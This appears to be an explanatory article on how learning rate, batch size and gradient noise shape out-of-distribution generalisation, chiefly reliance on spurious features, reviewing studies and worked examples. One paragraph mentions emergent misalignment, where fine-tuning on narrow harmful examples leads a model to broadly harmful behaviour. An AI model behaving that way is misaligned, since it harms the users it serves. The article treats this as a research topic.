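# How learning rate and gradient noise affect out-of-distribution generalisation

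## What are learning rate, gradient noise and out-of-distribution generalisation?

Almost every modern neural network is trained by gradient descent. A network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss function measures how badly its outputs fit the training examples. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change as each weight increased. Each training step computes the gradient and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and training repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The learning rate, or step size, multiplies the gradient, so it sets how far the weights move.

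Computing the gradient over all the training data would be far too slow, so engineers usually estimate it from a small random sample. The error in this estimate is the gradient noise. A learning rate that is too large makes training diverge, and one that is too small wastes computing time. Two networks trained with different learning rates or amounts of gradient noise can reach the same training loss but perform differently on data unlike the training data. Performance on such data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation.

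Studies repeatedly find that large steps often reduce a network's reliance on misleading features when it starts from random weights. They also find that when a pretrained model is fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller and more specific dataset, small steps usually preserve what it could already do. Whether these findings really conflict depends partly on definitions, since "noise", "out of distribution" and "learning rate" can each mean more than one thing.

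### One step of training

Write θ for the weights, η for the learning rate and B for the number of examples in a minibatch, the random sample behind each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With ĝ for the average gradient over the minibatch, the update is

θ ← θ − ηĝ

Now let g be the gradient over the whole training set, and let ξ = ĝ − g be the gradient noise. Substituting gives

θ ← θ − ηg − ηξ

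The term ηg is the step that training on the full dataset would take. The term ηξ is a random deviation from that step, which averages to zero because the minibatch is a random sample.

How big are the kicks? Averaging B independent quantities divides their variance by B. So if the gradients of single examples have standard deviation σ for some weight, the noise in that weight's minibatch gradient has variance σ²/B. (This assumes that the training set is much larger than the minibatch. When the minibatch is the entire training set, there is no noise at all.)

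The kick itself is η times the noise, so each step adds variance η²σ²/B to the weight. But a step at one learning rate is not comparable with a step at another. A better unit of training time is 1/η steps, because over that many steps a constant gradient of 1 moves a weight by exactly 1, whatever the learning rate. The variances of independent kicks add up, so the noise accumulated per unit of training time is

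(1/η) × η²σ²/B = ησ²/B

Only the ratio η/B matters here. Take a per-example standard deviation of 2, so that σ² = 4:

| Learning rate η | Batch size B | Steps per unit of time | Variance per step | Variance per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 0.2 | 16 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Doubling the learning rate and the batch size together leaves the accumulated noise at 0.025. The runs with and without this change both process 160 examples per unit of time, so they make the same progress per pass through the data (epoch), though not per step. Doubling the learning rate alone doubles the noise.

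Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues made a stronger claim from this arithmetic in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017). They approximated SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which describes a continuous path with continuous random noise, and showed that the learning rate η and batch size B enter the equation only as η/B. As long as the approximation holds, two runs with the same ratio should follow the same course. They tested this by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A run with η = 0.001 and B = 128 produced nearly the same learning curve as one with η = 0.005 and B = 640. When they increased the batch size, scaling the learning rate in proportion to it matched the original curve better than scaling by its square root. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives the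 same ratio, with an extra factor for the size of the training set, and reports that the best batch size rose linearly with the learning rate.

Raising the learning rate without changing the batch size both lengthens the steps and increases the noise. If the differential equation described training exactly, step length would affect only the speed of training, and any other apparent effect of the learning rate would be due to noise.

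The proportional rule breaks down when the learning rate is large or the batch is small, and *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) analyses why. The equation also assumes that the noise follows a bell curve. *Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise* (Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) tested that assumption by projecting the noise from 1,000 minibatches onto 1,000 random directions. At a batch size of 4,096 the projections looked like bell curves throughout training, at 256 they did so only early on, and at 32 they never did. The variance sum in the table still holds, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the noise. But the claim that η/B alone determines the effect of the noise becomes doubtful, which matters because many of the interesting effects on generalisation appear with large steps and small batches.

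### Schedules and optimisers

Most training runs vary the learning rate according to a rule called the learning-rate schedule, which usually combines up to three phases. Warmup raises the rate from near zero to its peak, so that the first updates, made when the gradients are least reliable, don't move the weights to a bad region. A constant phase holds the rate at its peak, and decay lowers it, often to zero.

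Decaying the learning rate works because it reduces the noise in the weight updates. Near a minimum the full gradient shrinks towards zero but the gradient noise doesn't, so the weights keep moving around the lowest point without settling into it. For a single weight in a bowl-shaped loss, with the numbers from the table's first row, this movement keeps the average loss about 0.006 above the minimum. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cuts that excess to a tenth. *On Learning Rates and Schrödinger Operators* (2020) reports the same dependence for SGD, where the error at which training levels off drops markedly as the learning rate decays. Since the noise depends on η/B, a larger batch should have the same effect as a smaller learning rate, as *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) argues.

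A schedule also makes "the learning rate" ambiguous. A single quoted figure is usually the peak. If the learning rate falls linearly from a peak of 0.5 to zero, it is below 0.25 for half the run, and the run finishes with almost no noise, while a run that stays at 0.5 still has plenty of noise at the end.

The optimiser is the rule that turns a gradient into an update. SGD subtracts the minibatch gradient times η, often after averaging it with recent gradients (momentum). Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so every weight moves by roughly η per step whether its gradients are large or tiny. Muon takes the momentum-averaged gradient for a whole weight matrix and adjusts it so that the update has about equal strength in every direction the gradient contains. A learning rate of 0.001 therefore has a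 quite different effect under each optimiser, and the η/B rule above applies to plain SGD.

### What studies mean by out of distribution

Any change in the data counts as a distribution shift, and researchers have tested the effect of learning rate on at least four kinds that have little in common.

The most studied kind of out-of-distribution generalisation concerns misleading correlations. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The lesion's appearance is a core feature, which predicts the diagnosis both in the training photographs and in the clinic, while the ink is a spurious feature, which predicts it only in the photographs. A harmless lesion with ink around it would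 be a bias-conflicting example, because the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

Tests for this kind of shift weaken the correlation, remove it or reverse it. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) gives the usual formal version, in which each combination of label and spurious attribute forms a group and the score is the accuracy on the worst group. The choice of score can change which training method ranks higher. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes a text classifier whose training data linked mentions of an actor to the label. After ordinary training, accuracy was 0.759 on test texts without the cue, 0.870 where the cue pointed to the right answer and 0.574 where it pointed to the wrong one. A method designed to discourage such shortcuts scored 0.716, 0.726 and 0.671. Ordinary training has the higher average across the three conditions, 0.734 to 0.704, even though its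 classifier depends far more on the shortcut.

Other studies test on new domains, where the images come from a new source, or on corrupted inputs, where blur, noise or artificial snow has been added. Neither kind of test has a planted cue. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. Models that were robust to artificial changes were often little or no more robust to unmodified photographs from new sources. A result about pixelated images is therefore weak evidence about images from a different camera or country.

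With pretrained models, "out of distribution" often means abilities unrelated to the fine-tuning data. For example, a language model fine-tuned on medical questions might get worse at arithmetic. Retention is how much of the earlier ability survives fine-tuning, and transfer is how far the newly learned skill extends beyond the fine-tuning data. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

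Finally, some researchers test how a model behaves on prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning task. This became a separate research topic with work on emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. The test questions often have no correct answer. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), for instance, includes questions about what the model would wish for and what it would do as ruler of the world. The paper defines the misalignment rate as the share of valid, coherent answers that score below 30 for alignment.

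One learning rate is unlikely to be best for all of these. To ignore surgical ink, a model has to avoid learning a feature that helps it fit the training data, whereas retention requires it to keep something it has already learned that the training data doesn't cover.

### What to hold equal

Suppose a researcher trains two networks for the same number of steps, one with a large learning rate and one with a small one, and the first does better on the shifted data. The second network has also made less progress in training, which could explain the difference even if the learning rate has no other effect on generalisation.

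The learning rate can greatly change how far training gets in a fixed number of steps. Suppose a single weight starts at distance 1 from the best value in a bowl-shaped loss, and each noiseless step removes a fraction η of the remaining distance. After 20 steps, the distance is 0.12 at η = 0.1 and 0.82 at η = 0.01. The slower run needs about 210 steps to get as close as the faster one. If networks pick up some features early and others late, then comparing the two rates at 20 steps mostly compares an early network with a late one, and training longer at the small rate might have closed the gap entirely.

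The remedy is a matched comparison, in which the models reach the same training loss or the same in-distribution accuracy before being tested on shifted data. Both kinds of matching have problems. Matching on training loss gives the slow run more steps and more passes through the data, so the runs differ in training length instead. It also mixes in the noise floor, because a run still at its peak learning rate has a higher loss than a decayed run that has learned the same things. Once both losses are close to zero, matching them gives little information about when each network got there. Matching on in-distribution accuracy comes closer to the practical question of which of two models that look equally good on ordinary test data is safer to deploy, but it may require stopping one run midway, and the choice of stopping point can determine the result.

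The three designs therefore answer different questions. Comparing runs at equal steps shows how much each learning rate achieves in a fixed number of updates. Comparing them at equal training loss shows whether models that fit the training data equally well differ on other data. Comparing them at equal in-distribution accuracy shows whether ordinary testing would have missed the difference. A claim that the learning rate itself changes OOD behaviour is much better supported if it holds under more than one of these comparisons.

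### Effective robustness

Exact matching is often impossible, for example when the models already exist. Taori and colleagues proposed a correction for that situation. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points rather than 5, so which model seems more robust depends on whether we compare shifted accuracy or the size of the drop.

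Taori and colleagues began from an empirical regularity. Across 78 standard ImageNet models, accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted accuracy on a newly collected test set almost perfectly. The points fall on a straight line once each accuracy α is converted to its logit, log(α/(1 − α)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Call the shifted accuracy that this line predicts β. The effective robustness of a model f is then what it achieves above the prediction:

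ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

where acc_ID is accuracy on the standard test and acc_OOD accuracy on the shifted one. If the line predicted 70% for the first model in the example and 80% for the second, their effective robustness would be +5 and −4 points. A model on the line scores zero, however accurate it is.

A model with high effective robustness is not necessarily useful. On a test of near-identical video frames, networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. Yet a group of these networks that shared a standard architecture was on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same architecture without the special training. Their accuracy on those frames exceeded the prediction only because their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that the prediction was low. Taori and colleagues therefore also report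 the change in shifted accuracy, and say that a useful method should improve both measures.

The measure also needs a sensible baseline. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the usual version relies on a single in-distribution test set, which becomes a problem when the models were trained on different data. Comparisons between learning rates on one dataset mostly avoid this problem, but not the one in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), where handwritten digits carried a spurious colour and some training labels were wrong. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher accuracy on shifted data when few labels were wrong, but lower accuracy when many were. Stopping training before the networks had memorised the wrong labels restored the positive relation. Since the learning rate affects how quickly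 a network memorises, a baseline taken from other people's models could be badly misleading here. The stopping point also matters in fine-tuning. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, found that effective robustness appeared partway through and was gone by the end.

### Same recipe, different seed

Even a comparison that matches loss, accuracy and everything else can mislead, because training is random. The random seed sets the starting values of any untrained weights and the order of the training examples. Around 2019 and 2020, researchers found that the seed could decide how a network behaved on shifted data.

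In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, 100 times on MNLI, a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the examples. On ordinary test data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shallow cues such as word overlap. Some of its items swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although the words are the same. On these items, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%.

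In other words, some of these networks had learned a little syntax and others were treating sentences roughly as bags of words, but the ordinary test did not distinguish them. Later work summarised in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) found that the better and worse generalisers sit in separate basins of the loss, so they appear to be distinct solutions. Example order determines the particular gradient noise in a run, but not its amount. If that noise, together with a few starting weights, can change accuracy by 66 points, a single pair of runs at two learning rates gives very little evidence about the effect of learning rate.

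D'Amour and colleagues called a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained a standard image classifier on ImageNet 50 times with different random seeds. Ordinary accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while accuracy on heavily pixelated images averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images. They also produced 100 language models, from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tunings each, and had them rate the similarity of sentences about men, women and various professions. Scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between the models' gender associations and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. They suspected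 that seeds were only the simplest example, and listed "step size schedules chosen for trainability" among the convenient choices that could change a model's behaviour in use.

The variation isn't always so large. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and separated real differences between them from chance differences due to the finite test set. The real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary distribution and 0.257 on a set of sketches, which is more than seven times as large but still tiny next to HANS. Pretraining also looks fairly stable. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, ran 45 new pretraining runs of small language models and found highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outlier runs. In fine-tuning, the variation differs widely between tasks. *Assessing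 the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy across five seeds of 12.83 on one language task and 0.07 on another.

These spreads determine how many runs a study needs. With five seeds at each of two learning rates, the standard error of the difference between the two average accuracies is about 0.63 times the standard deviation between seeds. That is 0.16 points on ImageNet sketches, which is small enough to detect a half-point effect, and 1.5 points on pixelated images. On the subject-object items in HANS, where the standard deviation was 17 points, the standard error is nearly 11 points, so the learning rate would have to shift accuracy by more than 20 points before anyone could be confident of the effect.

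Evaluation also adds randomness when a language model samples its answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from changing only the evaluation seed, with the largest on mathematics tests of only 30 or 40 questions. Averaging repeated evaluations reduces this randomness, but not the variation between training runs.

A study comparing learning rates needs several seeds at each rate, because the spread between seeds may differ from one rate to another. When Jordan raised the rate from 0.5 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in the networks' true accuracy rose about fivefold.

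## Do larger learning rates make models trained from scratch rely less on spurious features?

Networks trained from random weights usually rely less on spurious features when the learning rate is larger, provided it isn't so large that training becomes unstable. The broadest evidence comes from *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained the same networks on the same data at different learning rates, then tested them on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label. Accuracy on those tests generally rose with the learning rate, in some cases by more than 50 points, though the reason for the rise is much less settled.

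### Training with a planted cue

Six of the datasets contain a cue that researchers put there deliberately:

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Bias-conflicting share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Odd or even number of ones in a long bit string | The same for a shorter bit string | 10% |
| Moon-star | Shape (moon or star) | Quadrant of the image the shape is in | 10% |
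| Colored MNIST | Shape of a handwritten digit | Colour of the digit | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | 2.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Object in a photograph | Type of image corruption | 10% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Object in a photograph | Handwritten digit shown with it | 10% |

In each dataset, the core feature always gives the right label, while the spurious feature is easier to learn but sometimes wrong. In the test data, the spurious feature is unrelated to the label, so a network that used only colour would score about 10% on Colored MNIST, which has ten digits.

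Barsbey and colleagues trained with SGD at a constant learning rate and a batch size of 100, without penalties on the weights, and stopped once the network classified every training example correctly. They averaged results over at least three random seeds and left out any learning rate at which even one seed diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy. This keeps failed runs out of the averages but also removes the highest learning rates, so the curves don't show how quickly the benefit disappears above the best rate. The benefit does disappear, since *Where do large learning rates lead us* reports that networks trained with initial rates above an optimal range fail to extract meaningful patterns from the data.

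The main figures rescale every curve to its own range, so a gain of 0.1 points would look as large as a gain of 50 points. The supplement gives the unscaled numbers. The table below shows the lowest and highest test accuracy (%) that each network reached across the learning rates tried, which did not necessarily occur at the smallest and largest rates.

| Dataset | Fully connected | Small convolutional | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet101-2 |
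|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 72.7–76.1 | 88.2–91.5 | 68.3–91.5 | 55.7–86.4 | 61.6–85.3 |
| Double MNIST | 69.3–72.5 | 84.0–94.6 | 85.4–95.6 | 42.0–95.7 | 43.1–96.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 46.9–51.9 | 43.6–48.5 | 35.2–47.8 | 36.3–45.5 | 37.8–47.2 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 35.2–35.4 | 24.5–41.7 | 26.2–47.5 | 23.3–34.4 | 24.9–33.5 |

(The ResNets are standard image networks with many layers. The fully connected networks had an easier task on the last two datasets, with 25% conflicting examples, because they did so badly at 10%.)

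On the two synthetic datasets, where guessing gives 50%, accuracy ranged from 55.3% to 85.7% for parity and from 74.3% to 81.2% for moon-star.

Most of these gaps are far too large to be chance variation across three seeds, but the smallest could be. The highest of several noisy averages always exceeds the lowest, even if the learning rate has no effect, so the 0.1-point gap for the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR isn't evidence of an effect.

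Barsbey and colleagues also argue that the learning rate matters more for larger networks, citing the gaps on Colored MNIST of roughly 4 points for the fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for ResNet50. But on MNIST-CIFAR the gap is 21 points for ResNet18 and 11 for ResNet50. They also tested the networks over different ranges of learning rates, which makes the gaps hard to compare.

Testing on data with the same colour correlation as the training set would barely reveal this difference. Suppose ResNet50 gets every Colored MNIST digit right when the colour agrees with the label. Test-set scores of 55.7% and 86.4% then imply accuracies of about 51% and 85% on digits whose colour conflicts with the label. On new data with the training correlation, where one digit in forty conflicts, the two networks would score 98.8% and 99.6%.

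Too little training doesn't seem to explain the small-rate networks' results. All the networks fitted the training labels perfectly, though their training losses could still differ. In a further check on Colored MNIST, Barsbey and colleagues kept training until the loss also fell below 0.00001. The pattern was the same, and test accuracy barely changed after a network had fitted the training labels. This check comes close to comparing the networks at equal training loss, but it didn't match them on in-distribution accuracy.

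The result also holds when training ends at a lower rate. On Colored MNIST, a ResNet18 whose learning rate fell to a tenth after 1,000 steps showed the same pattern. In another experiment, which the paper says used CIFAR-10, the rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.001 at different points in training. Waiting 1,000 steps before the drop gave almost the full benefit of staying at 0.1 throughout. With 50,000 images and a batch size of 100, that is two passes through the data. Since these networks finished at the small rate, noise at the end of training can't explain their advantage.

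The pattern also held with Adam on Colored MNIST, and with PSGD, an optimiser that rescales gradients using estimates of the loss's curvature. The PSGD runs used a schedule with warmup, a constant phase and decay. A ResNet50 trained this way had the widest range of results, from 24.2% to 93.1% over rates from 0.000001 to 0.01. Evidently, a network can fit the training data and still depend heavily on colour if its starting rate is small enough.

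### Is the learning rate special?

Raising the learning rate is only one way to get these gains. Barsbey and colleagues trained ResNet18s while varying six other things in turn. Two were batch size and momentum. Two were penalties on the weights: L1 penalises their absolute size and L2 their squares. Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. ASAM is a form of sharpness-aware training, which seeks flat regions of the loss. The table gives the best test accuracy (%) each one reached:

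| What they varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2 | 47.5 | 96.4 |
| Batch size | 90.3 | 46.2 | 96.6 |
| Momentum | 91.2 | 46.4 | 95.7 |
| L1 penalty | 90.3 | 46.1 | 95.9 |
| L2 penalty | 89.7 | 47.1 | 97.1 |
| Focal loss | 91.8 | 40.4 | 95.9 |
| ASAM | 91.0 | 34.1 | 95.8 |
| L2 penalty at a high learning rate | 94.3 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

Apart from focal loss and ASAM on MNIST-CIFAR, the methods all work about equally well. On Double MNIST, a large learning rate ranks third. The paper's case for large learning rates is that they also make networks compressible, meaning that the networks stay accurate after many of their neurons are deleted, and make neurons respond more selectively to the core feature. For reducing reliance on spurious features alone, a large learning rate has little advantage over an L2 penalty, though combining the two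 works slightly better. However, *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work as Intended?* shows that penalties can suppress causal features along with spurious ones.

Raising momentum is largely another way of raising the learning rate, rather than a separate remedy. With a momentum coefficient μ, each gradient eventually moves the weights 1/(1 − μ) times as far as it would without momentum. Raising μ from 0.1 to 0.99, as these runs did, therefore resembles a 90-fold increase in the learning rate.

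Varying the batch size is more informative, because smaller batches make the gradient noisier without raising the learning rate. Shrinking the batch raised accuracy on Colored MNIST from 68.4% to 90.3%, about as much as raising the learning rate did, so longer steps can't be the whole explanation. (The supplement lists batch-size values from 0.01 to 0.3333, which look like reciprocals of 100 and 3.) The ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B, sets the noise per unit of training time and rises in both cases.

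Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) focus on batch size in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*. They confirm that moderately large learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features, and report that smaller batches strengthen the effect. SGD's implicit regularisation gets stronger as the learning rate rises or the batch size falls. *The Silent Helper* likewise finds that strengthening this regularisation improves accuracy on the worst group, and that better overall generalisation doesn't fully explain the improvement.

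A third-party summary, Paper Notes' *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, gives figures for the experiments of Mirzaie and colleagues. With 5% conflicting examples, they tried six learning rates at each batch size and kept the best worst-group accuracy:

| Batch size | Colored MNIST | Domino | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 67.5 | 59.3 | 79.7 | 46.0 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 56.3 | 77.7 | 51.9 |
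| 64 | 67.5 | 51.9 | 67.9 | 40.5 |
| 256 | 64.7 | 43.4 | 68.2 | 45.0 |

(Domino images pair two pictures, one of which is the cue; Waterbirds and CelebA contain photographs of birds and of faces.)

On Domino and Waterbirds, raising the learning rate did not bring large batches close to the performance of small ones, although it should have if only η/B mattered. One reason may be that training would have become unstable before the learning rate was large enough. According to Paper Notes, worst-group accuracy rose with the learning rate up to an optimum and then fell. The CelebA results are too irregular to show much beyond an advantage for one batch size.

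*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found a much smaller effect when it varied the batch size on seven datasets, including CelebA and Waterbirds. Worst-case performance on CelebA tended to fall slightly as batches grew, but the effect on fairness was minor and inconsistent across datasets. The paper recommends giving batch size a low priority when tuning.

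The effect of the learning rate can reverse when another setting changes. *Rank2Replace* (2026) includes results for Group DRO, a training method that puts extra weight on whichever group the model currently handles worst. Without weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.3%. With a weight decay of 0.1, the same change lowered it from 58.2% to 49.3%. This doesn't contradict the results for ordinary training, because Group DRO already corrects for the spurious feature, but it does mean that whether to raise the learning rate depends on the other training settings.

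### Natural photographs

Barsbey and colleagues also used two datasets of natural photographs with known spurious features. In their version of CelebA, the core feature is the person's gender and the spurious feature is hair colour. In Waterbirds, the task is to classify a bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the spurious feature is the background. In both experiments, they took a Swin Transformer (an image network) already trained on ImageNet and trained it further with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

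These are therefore fine-tuning results and can't support a claim about training from scratch, though they point in the same direction. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA ranged from 40.9% to 48.2% over learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.0001, and Waterbirds showed a similar pattern. The 7-point gain is modest compared with the gains on the planted cues, and even at the best learning rate the model misclassified more than half of the worst group.

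For natural photographs and networks trained from scratch, the evidence is less direct. Large learning rates often improve accuracy on ordinary test sets, and Barsbey and colleagues suspected that this was partly because standard datasets contain unnoticed spurious features. For example, an animal might usually appear against the same background, and a network that relied on the background would fail on the exceptions.

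To look for this, they trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes), using ten seeds at a high learning rate and ten at a low one. They then selected test images that more than 75% of the high-rate networks but fewer than 25% of the low-rate networks classified correctly. For these images they drew attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the network's answer. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gradually changes a baseline image into the real one and adds up the output's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. The important pixels were often in the background or in patches of colour and texture for the low-rate networks, but tended to follow the object's outline for the high-rate networks.

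Choosing images this way guarantees that the maps compare networks that mostly fail with networks that mostly succeed. To go beyond hand-picked examples, Barsbey and colleagues measured the entropy of the map, which is high when importance is spread widely over the image, and the percentage of importance that fell on the background, as located by a separate image-segmentation model. Higher learning rates reduced the use of background and texture on the CIFAR datasets, and results on ImageNet were similar.

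This evidence is less direct than the Colored MNIST result, where errors are counted after the cue is removed. Nobody has labelled the spurious features in CIFAR-10. A background can be informative, and a network can respond to the background without its predictions depending on it. Double MNIST gives the maps some support. Its core and spurious digits occupy different pixels, and attribution to the core digit rose and fell with an independent measure based on the network's neurons. A stronger test on CIFAR would swap the backgrounds and check whether networks trained at low learning rates lose more accuracy.

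### Confident mistakes

Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation that starts from an earlier finding that networks learn simple spurious features before more complex core ones. For a while, the network therefore classifies the aligned examples correctly and the conflicting ones incorrectly. During this phase, large steps make the weights grow quickly, which also increases the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. Larger logits make the network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones.

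The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy (called logistic loss when there are two classes), treats confident right and wrong answers very differently. Let m be the margin, meaning the difference in logits by which the network favours the class that the spurious feature suggests. Then

loss on an aligned example = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

loss on a conflicting example = log(1 + eᵐ)

As m grows, the first of these shrinks exponentially towards zero and the second grows roughly in line with m. Take a minibatch of 97 aligned and 3 conflicting examples, all with the same margin:

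| Margin | Loss per aligned example | Loss per conflicting example | Conflicting share of the loss | Conflicting share of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 11% | 8% |
| 3.48 | 0.030 | 3.507 | 78% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 96% | 82% |

The last column adds up the absolute size of each example's gradient with respect to the logits. At a margin of 1, the three conflicting examples contribute little more than their share of the dataset. At a margin of 5, they supply most of the gradient, so training proceeds almost as if they had been given more weight. Barsbey and colleagues prove more generally that if a network follows the spurious feature, multiplying all its logits by k makes the ratio of conflicting to aligned loss grow like k·e^(αk), where α is the original margin on the aligned examples.

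The middle row helps to explain why step size might matter. Aligned examples push the margin up and conflicting ones push it down. If the network can only change how confidently it follows the spurious feature, the two effects balance at m = log(97/3), about 3.48. Very small steps would raise the margin to that value and keep it there, with the conflicting examples supplying at most half of the gradient. A large step can overshoot that value, after which the conflicting examples dominate the gradient. Real networks have many other ways to change their answers, so this only illustrates how overshooting could work. Barsbey and colleagues rely on earlier research for the rapid growth of the logits and don't derive it.

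The last part of the explanation is how large gradients lead the network to use a different feature. On this account, the conflicting examples produce updates large enough to break up the parts of the network that rely on the spurious feature. Small updates don't cause this disruption, so the network can keep using the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions.

Barsbey and colleagues offer a second proof, but it assumes a lot. It divides the network into core and spurious parts and assumes that the core part has already learned a stable rule, so the conflicting examples produce almost no gradient there. It then follows almost directly that the gradient falls mainly on the spurious part. They justify the assumption by tracking neurons in a ResNet18 on Colored MNIST. At a learning rate of 0.1, nearly all the neurons that responded mainly to digit shape after about ten steps still did so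 at the end of training, whereas neurons that responded mainly to colour were less stable. In a fully connected network, they also found that the use of colour increased and then dropped after a single large update.

### Does the explanation hold up?

Independent work supports several of its parts. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) supports the first step with a theoretical result for a simplified problem, but networks don't always learn the shortcut first. In experiments on Waterbirds, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) defined two shortcut labels, and the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly.

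Networks also commonly memorise exceptions. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that networks often classified minority groups perfectly in training but poorly in testing. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, showed that the fit to such examples is fragile, because a fixed disturbance to the inputs of a fully trained model changed its predictions on conflicting examples far more often than on aligned ones.

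Barsbey and colleagues rely mainly on a correlation to support their central claim that confident errors cause the improvement. They recorded the largest share of minibatch loss that conflicting examples reached at any point in training. Networks with a higher peak share had higher test accuracy, and the relationship was strong across datasets. But the learning rate changed both quantities, so the same correlation would appear if large steps improved robustness in some other way and also inflated the logits.

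Experiments that change the weighting directly are more convincing, and they show that extra weight on conflicting examples is enough to produce robustness. Kumar used the fragile predictions to identify likely conflicting examples, then rebalanced the training data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses another reweighting method and reports 95.1% worst-group accuracy on a coloured-digit dataset with only 1% conflicting examples. Barsbey and colleagues tested focal loss, a similar intervention, which nearly matched a high learning rate on Colored MNIST but fell 7 points short on MNIST-CIFAR. This suggests either that focal loss only roughly reproduces the reweighting from large steps or that large steps do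 more than reweight examples.

None of this establishes that large learning rates work through reweighting. One could test this by training at a high rate while capping the conflicting examples' share of the loss at the level seen with a low rate. If the network still ignored the cue, the explanation would be wrong. Barsbey and colleagues don't report such a test.

Changing the loss function is another way to test whether inflated logits explain why large steps help. Suppose the network is trained with squared error towards targets of +1 and −1, and its output has size m in the direction of the spurious feature. An aligned example then has a loss of (m − 1)² and a conflicting one (m + 1)². At m = 5 these are 16 and 36, so the three conflicting examples supply only 6.5% of the loss, against 96% under logistic loss. Squared error also penalises correct answers that overshoot their target. If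 large steps helped just as much with squared error, inflated logits would be an unlikely explanation.

The explanation also doesn't apply when the training data contain no conflicting examples. The spurious feature then always predicts the correct label, so following it produces no confident errors and there is nothing to reweight. The lowest share of conflicting examples in these experiments was 2.5%. If a hospital's doctors had inked every cancerous lesion and no harmless one, the hospital couldn't count on a larger learning rate to stop its model from relying on the ink, at least not through this mechanism.

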